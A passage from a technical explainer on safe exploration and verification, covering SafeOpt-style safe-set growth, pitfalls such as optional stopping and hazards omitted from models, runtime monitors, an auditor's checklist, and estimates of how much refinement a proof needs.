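SafeCommit's probes were harmless, and the tank's engineers could test the relief valve without flooding anything. But often the most informative experiment is the action whose safety is in question. Engineers could find out whether a tank is safe at 7 metres by filling it to 7 metres. The verifier blocks this while the verdict is undecided, and it stays undecided because nobody has filled the tank that high. The guardrail that rejected almost every arm of the exploding slot machine had the same problem.

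Level-set estimation is risky here because it measures on both sides of the threshold, and a measurement on the unsafe side may cause an accident. Safe exploration methods instead start from options known to be safe and work outwards, testing only what earlier results have shown to be safe.

### Growing a safe set from a seed

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt. It needs a "seed" set of safe options and a Lipschitz constant, L, for the harm. They wrote it for rewards that must stay above a limit. For harm that must stay below one, an untested option x′ joins the safe set if some option x already in the set satisfies:

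u(x) + L × d(x, x′) ≤ threshold

Here u(x) is the upper confidence limit on the harm at x, and d is the distance between the two options. SafeOpt works like this:

1. Use a Gaussian process to compute an interval for the harm at each option. Intervals can only narrow, so no option ever leaves the safe set.
2. Add every option that satisfies the rule.
3. Find the "expanders", which are the safe options that would add at least one new option if their harm turned out to be at the low end of its interval.
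4. Measure the most uncertain option among the expanders and those that might be the best choice, then return to step 1.

Suppose the tank's wall bulges as the water rises and may crack if the bulge exceeds 10 mm. The engineers know that 2 metres is safe and that each extra metre adds at most 2 mm, so L is 2. Their gauge is accurate to within 0.5 mm. The true bulge is 2 mm plus 1 mm per metre of water, but they don't know this. If the readings happen to be exact, the first three tests go as follows:

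| Level tested | Reading | Upper limit | Further rise allowed | Highest safe level shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 4 mm | 4.5 mm | 5.5 / 2 = 2.75 m | 4.75 m |
| 4.75 m | 6.75 mm | 7.25 mm | 2.75 / 2 = 1.38 m | 6.13 m |
| 6.13 m | 8.13 mm | 8.63 mm | 1.37 / 2 = 0.69 m | 6.81 m |

Each test covers half the remaining distance to 7.5 metres, so six tests get within 10 cm of it. With an L of 5, the same progress would take 18 tests. The wall is actually safe up to 8 metres, but above 7.5 the gauge's error pushes the upper limit over 10 mm. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with a given measurement error can show that options beyond this kind of cutoff are safe.

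With high probability, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe option and eventually finds nearly the best option it can reach safely. The proof assumes that the harm is smooth enough for the Gaussian process's intervals to be correct. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants don't use the Lipschitz constant L and rely entirely on those intervals.

In tests on simulated functions, SafeOpt did better than a simpler rule that always chose the most promising safe option. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored unrewarding options at the edge of the safe set, which were the ones that could enlarge it.

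### Exploring only towards the goal

*Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out that SafeOpt enlarges the safe set in all directions, even those known to be worse. Suppose the engineers can choose from 10 water levels and 10 pumping speeds. If they only want a higher level at normal speed, they may need to test only a few of the 100 combinations, and the model can stay coarse for fast pumping. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) shows that it is enough to reduce uncertainty near the boundary of the safe set, so its method can save effort by ignoring much of the interior.

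A goal-directed method keeps a pessimistic set of states it has shown to be safe and an optimistic set that also includes states that might be safe. It finds the most promising state that is only in the optimistic set, then takes measurements at states already shown to be safe, choosing measurements that could settle whether the promising state is safe.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE, an earlier method of this kind, to robots whose movements are partly random. In the grid version, the robot may head for a new state only if every place it might land is safe. It must also be able to return to the known safe set without passing through an unsafe state, even if it slips on the way.

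They compared this with a version of GoOSE that ignores randomness. In the first two tests below, a robot crossed terrain with hidden hazards. In the third, a robot arm had to push past objects of unknown weight without tipping them too far.

| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Ignores randomness | 35% | 65% |
| Grid, 80 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
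| Continuous terrain, 425 trials | Ignores randomness | 42% | 50% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 trials | The same, relaxed when stuck | 88% | 10% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Ignores randomness | 36% | 51% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 82% | 4% |
| Objects, 55 trials | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more randomness assumed | 76% | 0% |

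The grid test was hard because the robot made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The continuous version dropped the requirement that the robot be able to return, so it could get stuck. Shinde and colleagues blame the remaining violations in this version mainly on poor settings for the Gaussian process.

The relaxed version narrows its safety intervals by 1% each time the robot gets stuck, until they extend only 1.45 standard deviations from the prediction. About 7% of a normal distribution lies above that limit. This helped more robots reach the goal, but the robot accepts more risk without learning anything new, so it isn't refinement.

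### How far safe exploration can go

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, asked where this process ends. Their model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action. The "feasible zone" contains the states and actions from which the system can stay safe forever, whichever of those next states occur. Their method computes the largest feasible zone, collects data throughout it, uses the Lipschitz constant to rule out possible next states elsewhere, and repeats. The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain, and exploration ends when neither can improve.

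They also proved that the zone can't grow unless data from inside it reveal something about what happens outside, so some assumption like smoothness is unavoidable.

They tested the method on three small simulated systems without randomness. It caused no violations.

| System | Rounds | Share of the truly safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Mass pushed along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
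| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

For the sliding mass, the final model was exact throughout the safe zone, so the method had found every safe action. Outside the zone, the model still allowed an average of 5.6 wrong next states for each state and action. For the pendulum, the missing half may have been out of reach, or the method may have missed it because it only approximates the best possible model.

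Small changes in the starting assumptions had large effects. The true Lipschitz constant for the sliding mass was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.90, the method still found the whole safe zone, but with 2.00 it found only 1%. The method also started with exact knowledge of a small region. Reducing that region's radius from 2 to 1 cut the share of the safe zone it found from 100% to 0.4%.

The tank can show a similar effect if the engineers can set the level only in whole metres. With an L of 2 they reach 6 metres, but with an L of 6 they never get past 2 metres, because the first test leaves room for only 5.5 mm of extra bulge and the next metre might add 6 mm.

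Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of L and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. This is risky if nobody knows the true value, because successful exploration doesn't show that the estimate is still high enough.

### Learned models that avoid their own blind spots

Listing every state is impractical for systems with many variables. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, train several neural networks to predict what happens next and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing data. They then train a safety filter inside this learned model, penalizing both failure and entry into regions where the predictions are uncertain. The filter controls which actions the real system may take, and the data from those actions gradually enlarge the region where the model is reliable.

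They tested the method on a cart that had to balance a pole while moving almost to the end of its track, and on a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables. The cart failed at most once in each of 10 training runs. In both tasks, the method had at least 100 times fewer failures than the methods they compared it with. When they checked the cart's model, its predictions were accurate throughout the region where the method relied on it, and in a considerable area beyond.

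However, the method first needed 30,000 interactions for the cart and 4,000,000 for the walker, all collected without safety constraints. Existing records could replace these interactions, but where there are none, collecting the data is still risky. The trusted region also grew less in the walker's tests, which Eisele and colleagues see as a limitation in systems with many variables.

In *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this filter has no rigorous guarantee. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to providing a guarantee. Before each action, its filter looks for a plan that stays where the model is reliable and ends in a set of safe states, which grows as more plans succeed. The paper proves that the filter's predicted sets contain every state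 the system might reach, assuming, among other things, known limits on how quickly the system's behaviour changes. The version tested on a pendulum, a cart and a drone had fewer violations than an earlier filter, but its simplifications mean the guarantee no longer holds.

### Safe regions that exploration can't reach

Suppose a pump makes its pipes vibrate, and the vibration must not exceed 10 units. The pump is safe up to 35 turns per second and above 45, but between those speeds the pipes resonate and vibrate too strongly. Engineers who start at 20 can never use SafeOpt's rule to show that 60 is safe. If the rule approved a speed above 45 based on a test at or below 35, it would also approve the unsafe speeds in between, which can't happen if L and the measured limits are correct.

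Even a safe strip can block exploration. If the vibration between 35 and 45 were 9.8 and the gauge were accurate only to within 0.5, the upper limit would be 10.3. A better gauge would solve this problem but wouldn't help with the unsafe strip.

The engineers may be able to get around the strip if another variable affects the vibration. For example, if the pipes don't resonate at low flow, they could reduce the flow, raise the speed past 45 and then restore the flow, testing each step. Otherwise, as Yang and colleagues explain, exploration has to start again inside the separate region, and the engineers need other evidence that the new starting point is safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore aims only to find the best option in the largest safe set reachable from the seed.

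Some actions have no milder version to try first. Engineers can fill a tank part of the way, but they can't safely test a new species of fish in a reservoir by releasing only a few, because those few may breed.

### Substitutes for a direct trial

Other evidence can provide a new starting point or replace a dangerous trial, but each kind adds an assumption.

| Substitute | Assumption | How it can fail |
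|---|---|---|
| Simulator | It is accurate in conditions nobody has tried | It leaves out the pipes' resonance |
| Small-scale trial | Engineers know how size changes the result | A large wall has flaws that a small one lacks |
| Historical records | Past conditions resemble the new ones | Operators avoided the dangerous conditions |
| Reversible trial | There is time to notice a problem and undo it | A crack stays open after the water falls |

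An accurate simulator can make safe exploration unnecessary, but Yang and colleagues say perfect ones are rarely available for robots and self-driving cars. Learning a simulator from data may be quicker than building one by hand. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a small one-wheeled robot that needed only 11 minutes of real-world data to learn to race better than a standard controller could. But engineers can check a simulator only in conditions they are already allowed to try, and beyond those they have to add a margin for its error. For example, if the simulator predicts a vibration of 7 at 60 turns per second, the pump passes with a 30% margin, which gives 9.1, but fails with a 50% margin, which gives 10.5.

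Small-scale trials need a similar correction. A tank one-tenth the size, with the same proportions and material, has a tenth of the water pressure at its base and a tenth of the stress in its wall. Making the wall another ten times thinner would restore the stress, but the result would apply to the full-size tank only if cracking depends on stress alone.

Collecting records puts nobody at further risk. By the same calculation as for the valve tests, 598 past fills to the proposed level without an overflow would meet the threshold of 0.005 at 95% confidence, if the fills were independent and the next one is like them. But records are often sparse for the actions whose safety is in doubt.

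Reversible trials measure the real system, but they need a safety margin. Suppose the water rises by 2 cm a minute and takes 10 minutes to stop after the engineers react. It will rise another 20 cm, which could add 0.4 mm to the bulge when L is 2, so the engineers have to react before the upper limit passes 9.6 mm. Sui and colleagues describe earlier work that allowed only behaviour from which the system could recover, and note that such behaviour doesn't always exist.

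Reversible trials are usually the best choice when the engineers can reach the action in small steps, because they can check the real system at each step. They can't cross the pump's unsafe strip this way, so they would need records or a simulator to justify a starting point on the other side. They would have only that evidence to judge whether the first real test there was safe.

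## How targeted refinement can approve an unsafe action

The methods so far all aim to improve the model until a safe action passes, but an unsafe action can also pass this way. The engineers may check it so many times that it passes once by luck, or the model may leave out the hazard, so their refinements never address it.

### Testing until the action passes

In the valve experiment, 29 tests without a failure were enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the valve sticks in at most 10% of surges. Suppose one of the 29 tests fails. The engineers know that 46 tests with one failure would also have been enough, so they run 17 more. None of these fail, and they approve the action.

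Either rule would be sound if the engineers had chosen it in advance and kept to it. A valve that sticks in just over 10% of surges has a 4.7% chance of passing the first rule and a 4.8% chance of passing the second. But these engineers give a bad valve two chances:

- No failures in 29 tests: 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%
- One failure in 29 tests, then 17 clean tests: 29 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 2.5%

Together they approve it 7.2% of the time. Adding two more rules, each sound on its own, that allow two failures in 61 tests and three in 76 raises the figure to 10.3%. With no limit on extensions, a valve whose failure rate is exactly 10% is certain to pass eventually.

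Choosing how to split the model after looking at the data has the same effect. Suppose the valve fails the check overall, so the engineers search the records for a kind of weather in which it passes. If they try 20 kinds, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

### Dividing the error budget

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among all the times the engineers will look at the data. If each of two looks gets 2.5%, the valve passes after 36 tests with no failures, or after 54 in total with one failure. The engineers could instead keep the original 29-test rule, but it uses 4.7 of the 5 percentage points, so after one failure they would need 67 tests in total instead of 46.

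| Plan | Approves a valve with a rate of 10% | Approves a valve with a rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 29 tests, no failures | 4.7% | 56% |
| 46 tests, at most one failure | 4.8% | 77% |
| 29 clean, or extend to 46 after one failure | 7.2% | 79% |
| 36 clean, or extend to 54 after one failure | 3.6% | 73% |
| 29 clean, or extend to 67 after one failure | 5.0% | 71% |

Dividing the budget equally is slightly wasteful here, because some bad valves that would pass at the second look have already passed at the first. It also requires the engineers to know how many looks they will take.

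A *confidence sequence* removes that requirement. It is a range that the engineers update after every test, and with at least 95% probability it contains the true rate at all times. They can therefore stop testing whenever they like, even because the latest result was good.

One way to build it is to imagine someone betting against the claim that the valve sticks in at least 10% of surges. The bettor starts with £1 and suspects that the real rate is 2%. Each clean test multiplies the money by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each failure multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. If the claim is true, the money behaves like the stock price in the guarantee for the worst plausible theory, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20.

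The engineers approve the valve as soon as the money reaches £20. This takes 36 tests with no failures, 56 with one or 75 with two. To find the full range, they repeat the bet against every other possible rate and rule out each rate whose bet reaches £20. If the suspected rate of 2% is a poor guess, they will need extra tests, but the chance of error still can't rise above 5%.

### Checking the result on fresh data

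Budgets are hard to apply when engineers have explored the data freely, because nobody can list all the splits they might have tried. Engineers can instead divide the data into two parts, using the first to choose the groups, splits and variables to investigate, and the second to compute the final bound once. Trying more splits on the first part then doesn't increase the final bound's chance of error.

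Splitting the data leaves less for each purpose. It also works only once. If the check fails and the engineers use the result to refine the model, the second part is no longer fresh, so the next check needs new data and its own share of the error budget.

### Keeping the true model through every round

Engineers can also reuse the same data without using more of the budget, as long as every round of refinement relies on the same statistical claims. *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization* (Modares, 2026) does this for linear systems with noisy measurements, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control input, plus random noise.

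The engineers don't know the weights or the amount of noise. They need to know the noise to judge which weights fit the data, but they need the weights to work out how much of the data is noise. The method gets round this as follows:

1. Start with a range for each weight that is wide enough to include the true value. Use these ranges to compute a cautious upper limit on the noise.
2. For each candidate model, work out what noise must have occurred for that model to produce the recorded data. Discard the model if this noise is too closely related to earlier measurements, given the current limit. Real noise would be unrelated to them.
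3. Use the surviving models to compute a tighter limit on the noise.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the limit hardly improves.

Each new set of models lies inside the old one. The guarantee depends on two statistical claims about the noise that has already occurred, each with a 1% chance of being false. Both claims cover every round, so if both are true, the true model always stays in the set. This happens with at least 98% probability, however many rounds there are.

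Modares tested this on a simulated system with three state variables and one input, using 100 records of each length. The true model and the true noise level stayed within the computed limits in every run. The table shows how tight those limits were in the median case. The ranges for the weights were initially 0.200 wide.

| Samples in the record | Noise overestimated by a factor of | Average width of the ranges |
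|---|---|---|
| 100 | 246 | 0.200 |
| 200 | 224 | 0.200 |
| 500 | 54.7 | 0.200 |
| 1,000 | 2.56 | 0.153 |
| 5,000 | 1.26 | 0.065 |

With 100 or 200 samples, no number of rounds ruled out enough models to narrow the ranges. At 500 samples, 71% of the records contained enough information to tighten the noise limit without help from the starting ranges. Repeating the rounds is therefore safe but can't replace a longer record. A second check of the same data can help. In a separate set of 20 records, the median overestimate at 500 samples fell from 133 times to about 5 times when the method also compared the implied noise with past control inputs.

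The guarantee fails if the underlying method is biased. Ordinary least squares, a standard way to fit a model to data, assumes that the noise is unrelated to the measurements used for prediction, which is false when those measurements contain errors. In a test with larger measurement errors, a noise limit based on least squares was wrong in all 30 runs with 5,000 samples. More data made the least-squares estimate more precise but didn't bring it closer to the truth.

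Exposing a false assumption can take more data than tightening the bound. The method assumes that the noise at one moment doesn't depend on earlier noise. Modares deliberately broke this assumption and used the two checks to look for contradictions. With 1,000 samples, enough for the ranges to start narrowing in the main experiment, the test detected nothing. With 5,000 samples, it detected the most strongly dependent noise every time, but a milder case took 20,000.

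### Hazards that the model leaves out

Intersecting sets can keep the true model only if the first set contains it. Suppose the tank's level sensor sometimes fails and leaves the inlet open, causing an overflow in 0.8% of fills. The engineers' model doesn't include the sensor. They run their valve tests correctly, the upper bound on the probability of an overflow falls to 0.005, and the action passes even though the true probability is at least 0.008.

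Targeted refinement won't prompt anyone to inspect the sensor, because the model contains no group of states to split and no false alarm to replay. According to the model's figures, an inspection would have no value.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, measured how such a gap can go undetected in testing. A "mode" is a region where the system follows a different rule, such as a wall that stops a moving cart. In the main experiment, a simulated cart runs along a track with a small reward to the left and a large one to the right, behind a wall. The model predicts the cart's movement perfectly except that it omits the wall. The acceptance test compares the model with 40 runs in which the cart moves at random.

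If a single run has probability r of touching the wall, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is:

(1 − r)ᴺ

The table shows the effect of moving the wall further from the start. The planner, which uses the model to choose actions, ran for 20 episodes at each wall position.

| Wall position | Random runs that touch the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Planner's episodes that hit the wall |
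|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 100% |

The formula was accurate. In a separate check with the wall at 8, it predicted that 66.2% of acceptance tests would miss the wall, and 66.7% of 300 tests did.

Moving the wall away made it no less dangerous, but the test was less likely to find it. The model was missing the wall and predicted that driving right would lead to the large reward, so the planner drove into the wall and kept pushing against it for the rest of the episode. A planner chooses the actions with the best predicted results, and when the model is missing an obstacle, some bad actions have excellent predicted results.

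A stricter test wouldn't have helped. Aguilar Martín varied the allowed prediction error from a billionth to 0.3, and the chance of missing the wall stayed the same. The model without the wall is exactly right everywhere else, so its error can appear only in a run that reaches the wall.

If both the model and the real system change gradually, a passed test rules out large errors near the tested points. For the cart, only 1.9% of the planner's queries to the model fell in the region covered this way. This reasoning also wouldn't apply to a wall, because a wall is a sudden change.

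### Whether more data repairs the gap

Aguilar Martín also had language models write the program that predicts the movement, using a sample of 40 random runs and a description that left out the wall. The program had to reproduce the sample, and the language model could revise the program after seeing where it was wrong. The main tests used GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it.

When the sample never touched the wall, the program passed even though it had no wall in it, and the planner got stuck. This happened in all 20 separate samples with the wall at 8. Models with and without the wall fit such a sample equally well, so any learning method would have to guess from general knowledge whether the wall was there.

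If the sample did include the obstacle, the result depended on the obstacle's shape. For obstacles at a single position, such as the wall or a stop that limits a pendulum's swing, the language models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. Of the other six programs, two contained makeshift rules, which the test rejected, and four had the correct stop and a second one that didn't exist. These four passed because their samples never reached the nonexistent stop.

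The language models never found the rule for obstacles that cover an area in 156 attempts. In these tests, an object moves over a flat surface and stops abruptly at the edge of a round or square patch. The programs often replaced the patch with a straight boundary. With a round patch, the language model worked out the radius in all 20 cases when given the shape and the centre, but in none of the 20 when given only the shape. A simple circle-fitting calculation came close to the right answer on 12 of those 20 samples. The language model still failed in every case when the samples covered enough of the edge for that calculation to always succeed.

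Newer models may do better at this. These failures are also less dangerous than they sound, because the test rejected nearly all of the wrong programs once its sample included the patch, so a team would know that its model is wrong even though it can't fix it. The false passes came mainly from samples that missed the obstacle.

Fresh data catches some of these. Across all the experiments, 650 programs reproduced their own samples perfectly, but 40 of them failed on a fresh sample of the same size. Of those 40, 39 were wrong only at the obstacles. A fresh sample can also miss the wall. With the wall at 8, the formula gives a 63% chance that the first 40 runs miss it and a 40% chance that all 80 do.

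### Testing where the planner goes

Aguilar Martín recommends testing the model in the situations that the planner seeks out. Forty random runs usually missed the wall when it was at 8, but a single run under the planner's control would have found it. For the tank, the engineers could compare the model with reality at each stage of the controller's proposed filling schedule.

The result applies only to the planner tested. A second planner, which didn't search as far ahead, rarely considered paths through the wall and did almost as well with the wall missing from its model. Replacing that planner with a better one could therefore make the same omission dangerous. Correcting the model also changes where the planner goes, so the engineers have to test again after each correction and count each round as another look at the data.

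The planner can also learn from its own collisions. Aguilar Martín tried a "fence" that records where the model's predictions failed and cuts short any plan that crosses one of those places. For the wall and the pendulum's stop, one contact was enough in all 11 settings. The fence was less reliable with round patches, and in the hardest setting the planner still got stuck in 7 of 20 episodes. In every case the fence requires a first contact, which is acceptable when a cart bumps into a wall but not when a tank overflows, so dangerous actions need the smaller steps or substitutes described earlier.

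### Watching for errors during operation

A monitor can switch to a safe fallback when the model's predictions diverge from what happens, but it has to use real observations. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulates a car entering a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. One existing filter treats disagreement among several predictors as a warning. The predictors all learned from the same data, which didn't include the zone, so they agreed and were all wrong. Another filter, which checks whether the model's own safety estimates are consistent, also gave no useful warning, and the car crashed with both filters.

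Cao and Bansal instead measure the gap between each prediction and the next observation. Their filter uses recent gaps to estimate how far off the next prediction could be, then checks safety against the worst state within that distance. In the slippery zone the gap rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. They also tested it on a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When the model received delayed camera images, the best competing filter rescued half as many failing throws as theirs.

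The method's statistical guarantee is weak. It limits how often the prediction error exceeds the assumed distance, but not how often harm occurs. With the settings for a simulated arm, the guarantee allows the error to exceed that distance in up to 40% of the steps in a 170-step run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs. The filter can break that assumption by taking recovery actions that the calibration runs never included.

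Monitoring can respond only after an error appears, so it works only if the first error comes early enough. A tank that fills faster than predicted gives some warning, but a wall may crack suddenly without any. The engineers should check whether the time between the first detectable error and the harm is longer than the time they need to stop.

### Keeping a reserve and testing at random

The engineers can also set aside part of the threshold for causes that aren't in the model. If they reserve 0.002 of the 0.005, the modelled causes may account for at most 0.003. The valve may then stick in at most 6% of surges, and showing this takes 49 clean tests instead of 29. A valve that sticks in 2% of surges then has a 37% chance of passing, down from 56%.

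The size of the reserve is difficult to justify. Records of the same action don't help much, because with enough of them the engineers could approve the action without a model. Records of related actions are more useful. If 1,497 fills to lower levels included no overflow from an unmodelled cause, the engineers could be 95% confident that such causes have a probability of at most 0.002 at those levels. A sensor that causes an overflow in 0.8% of fills would probably have done so about 12 times. But these records can't reveal a problem that occurs only at the new level, such as a weak seam near the top of the wall. The reserve also has a 5% chance of error, which must be counted in the overall budget.

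Engineers should run some tests at random, regardless of where the model is uncertain. To have a 95% chance of finding a hazard that appears in a share r of runs, they need about 3/r random runs. That is about 300 runs for a hazard that appears in 1% of them, and about 1,250 for the cart's wall at position 10. If N random runs reveal no unmodelled hazards, engineers can be 95% confident that such hazards appear in at most about 3/N of such runs.

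Random tests should be drawn at random from the conditions in which the controller will operate. The cart's random movements were a poor test because they rarely resembled the planner's. No formula gives the right share of tests to make random, because that share depends on how much the model leaves out. A team that runs no random tests is assuming that its model leaves out nothing important.

### A checklist for an auditor

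An auditor who reviews a pass after targeted refinement can ask for the following:

1. The stopping rule, with the date on which the engineers wrote it. If they wrote it after seeing results, recompute the chance of error for every extension they might have made.
2. A log of every look at the data, including abandoned splits and failed checks. The error budgets should add up to no more than the stated total.
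3. The data behind the final bound. They should be separate from the data that guided the refinement, unless the bound holds for all rounds at once.
4. The reason for each possibility that the engineers removed from the model, and the assumption behind it.
5. The amount of data needed to detect that each assumption is false. If the record is shorter than that, a clean result says little about the assumption.
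6. A map of the situations in which the planner consults the model for this action, and the share of them that the engineers tested. Ask for a new one whenever the planner changes.
7. The number of random tests, N, and the conditions they came from. Compare 3/N with the reserve for unmodelled causes.
8. A list of hazards that the team discovered only after building the model, and how it found them. A long list calls for a larger reserve.
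9. The warning time that the monitor provides, and the time needed to stop safely.
10. A trial with a planted omission. Remove a known hazard from a copy of the model, repeat the whole process without telling the team which hazard is missing, and see whether anyone notices before the action passes.

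## How much has to be refined

Even refinement done honestly may take more computation or more tests than anyone is willing to do. The amount of work depends mainly on the margin, and adding up the detail needed at every point gives an estimate of the total.

### Adding up the pieces

Suppose the bound on each piece of the domain overshoots the highest harm in that piece by at most K times the piece's width, where K depends on the verifier. A piece closes once this error is no larger than the local margin, so pieces near a point x can be about margin(x)/K wide. With d variables, such a piece has a volume of (margin/K)ᵈ, and each unit of volume around x therefore holds about (K/margin)ᵈ pieces. Over the whole domain:

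number of pieces ≈ ∫ (K / margin(x))ᵈ dx

The integral adds up the pieces from every part of the domain. For the earlier example, where the harm was x − x², K is 1. With a threshold of 0.30, the margin is 0.05 + (x − 0.5)².

| Threshold | Smallest margin | Integral | Fewest pieces possible | Pieces from repeated halving | Equal pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 10.3 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
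| 0.26 | 0.01 | 27.5 | 27 | 37 | 100 |

The integral is very close to the smallest number of pieces that this bound allows. Repeated halving produces about a third to a half more pieces, because it allows only widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so most pieces are narrower than necessary.

The formula assumes that the action is safe. If the harm exactly reaches the threshold at a smooth peak, the integral is infinite, which is why the earlier search with a threshold of 0.25 never finished. If the action is unsafe, the amount of refinement depends on how soon the verifier finds a violation. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) therefore starts with the pieces most likely to contain one. The order matters much less for a proof, since every piece eventually has to be proved safe.

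The formula also applies only to splits of a continuous range. Shmuel and Katz note that splitting neurons produces a search tree that grows exponentially. For grouped states, even finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard.

### Certifying a maximum

*Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) proves a similar formula for a different problem. An algorithm searches for the maximum of an unknown function by evaluating it at points of its choice, given only a Lipschitz constant, L, for the function. It has to return a good point and a certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on how far that point's value is below the maximum. One of the paper's examples is a measure of nuclear hazard, for which a safety authority may require a worst-case guarantee.

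To certify a point to within ε, the best possible algorithm needs between c × I and C × I evaluations, where:

I = ∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ

The factor C doesn't depend on ε, and c shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). The lower limit applies even to an algorithm designed with full knowledge of the function. Both factors depend exponentially on the number of variables, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the count grows as ε falls than for predicting the count itself. Mathematicians had known the upper limit for one variable since 1991.

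A simple algorithm achieves the upper limit. Bachoc and colleagues call it c.DOO, and it works like this:

1. Evaluate the function at the centre of each cell, and add L times the cell's size to get an upper bound for the cell.
2. Split the cell with the highest upper bound.
3. Report the best value so far. The certificate is that highest upper bound minus the best value.
4. Repeat until the certificate is small enough.

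If the best value so far is 0.24 and no cell has an upper bound above 0.29, the certificate is 0.05.

The two formulas look alike because the margin at x equals max f − f(x) + ε when the threshold is ε above the peak. But the theorem covers algorithms that only evaluate the function at single points, and it includes a lower limit that applies to all of them. The threshold estimate is for a verifier that bounds the function over whole pieces. It has no such lower limit, because a verifier that uses the function's formula may find a better bound. In the earlier example, rewriting x − x² cut the proof from 15 pieces to one.

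### A constant function

Certifying that a point is good can be much harder than finding it. If the function is constant, the first point the algorithm tries is already the best, but certifying that takes about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations. With fewer, a narrow bump higher than ε could lie between the points it has checked. With L at 1 and ε at 0.01, that is about 100 evaluations for one variable, 10,000 for two and 10²⁰ for ten.

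With a threshold, too, targeting saves nothing when every part of the domain needs the same detail. If the harm is 0.25 everywhere and the threshold is 0.26, the margin is 0.01 and the integral is 100, the same as for equal pieces. The harm x − x² has the same smallest margin but takes only 27 pieces, because its margin is small only near the peak.

*The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) describes a similar imbalance in practice. Quick local searches usually find a good solution, and most of the effort goes into proving that nothing much better exists.

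Knowing the function's steepest slope exactly can remove the problem. Suppose the function's value is L times the distance from the centre of a ball of radius 1. The first evaluation, at the centre, gives 0, so no value in the ball can exceed L. The second, at the edge, gives L, so the search can stop. Bachoc and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would know the slope this precisely for an unknown function. With any higher estimate of L, the lower limit in their theorem applies.

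### The cluster of pieces around a peak

Suppose the harm has a smooth peak where the margin is ε, and the margin grows with the square of the distance from the peak. Within a distance of √ε, the margin is at most 2ε, so the pieces there must be about ε wide. That region has a volume of roughly ε^(d/2) and each piece has a volume of about εᵈ, so covering the region takes about ε^(−d/2) pieces. The rest of the domain adds only a constant factor. A uniform grid needs about ε^(−d) pieces, because it uses the finest width everywhere.

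With ten variables and a smallest margin of 0.01, targeted refinement cuts the number of pieces from about 10²⁰ to 10¹⁰. The region that needs the finest detail is less than a billionth of the domain, so almost all of the model can stay coarse, though the rest can still take ten billion pieces.

We need even fewer pieces if the error bound shrinks with the square of a piece's width. A piece can then be about √margin wide, and the integral becomes ∫ (K/margin)^(d/2) dx. We can divide the domain into shells around the peak, with margins from ε to 2ε, from 2ε to 4ε and so on. From one shell to the next, the radius and the allowed piece width both grow by a factor of about √2, so every shell needs about the same number of pieces. The number of shells, and therefore the total number of pieces, grows only with log(1/ε).

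For a margin of ε + (x − 0.5)² and K at 1, the estimates are:

| Smallest margin | Equal pieces, error proportional to width | Targeted pieces, error proportional to width | Targeted pieces, error proportional to width² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 27 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 95 | 7 |

In global optimization, the cluster problem is the crowding of small boxes around the best point. In *The cluster problem revisited*, Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013) counted the boxes needed to cover the points whose values are within ε of the best. With n variables, the number grows like ε^(−n/2) if the error is proportional to the box width, but doesn't depend on ε if the error is proportional to the width squared. This agrees with the count by shells, because Wechsung, Schaber and Barton counted only the innermost shell. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization*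 (2020) gives a count for the whole search, which grows like log(1/ε).

The size of the error matters as well as how fast it shrinks. Suppose the error is K times the width squared, and λ is the curvature at the peak in its flattest direction. Wechsung and colleagues proved that these numbers of boxes are enough near the peak:

| K | Boxes for n variables | Boxes for 10 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
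| Up to λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 21 |
| Up to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 201 |
| 4λ | Exponential in n | About 6.3 million |

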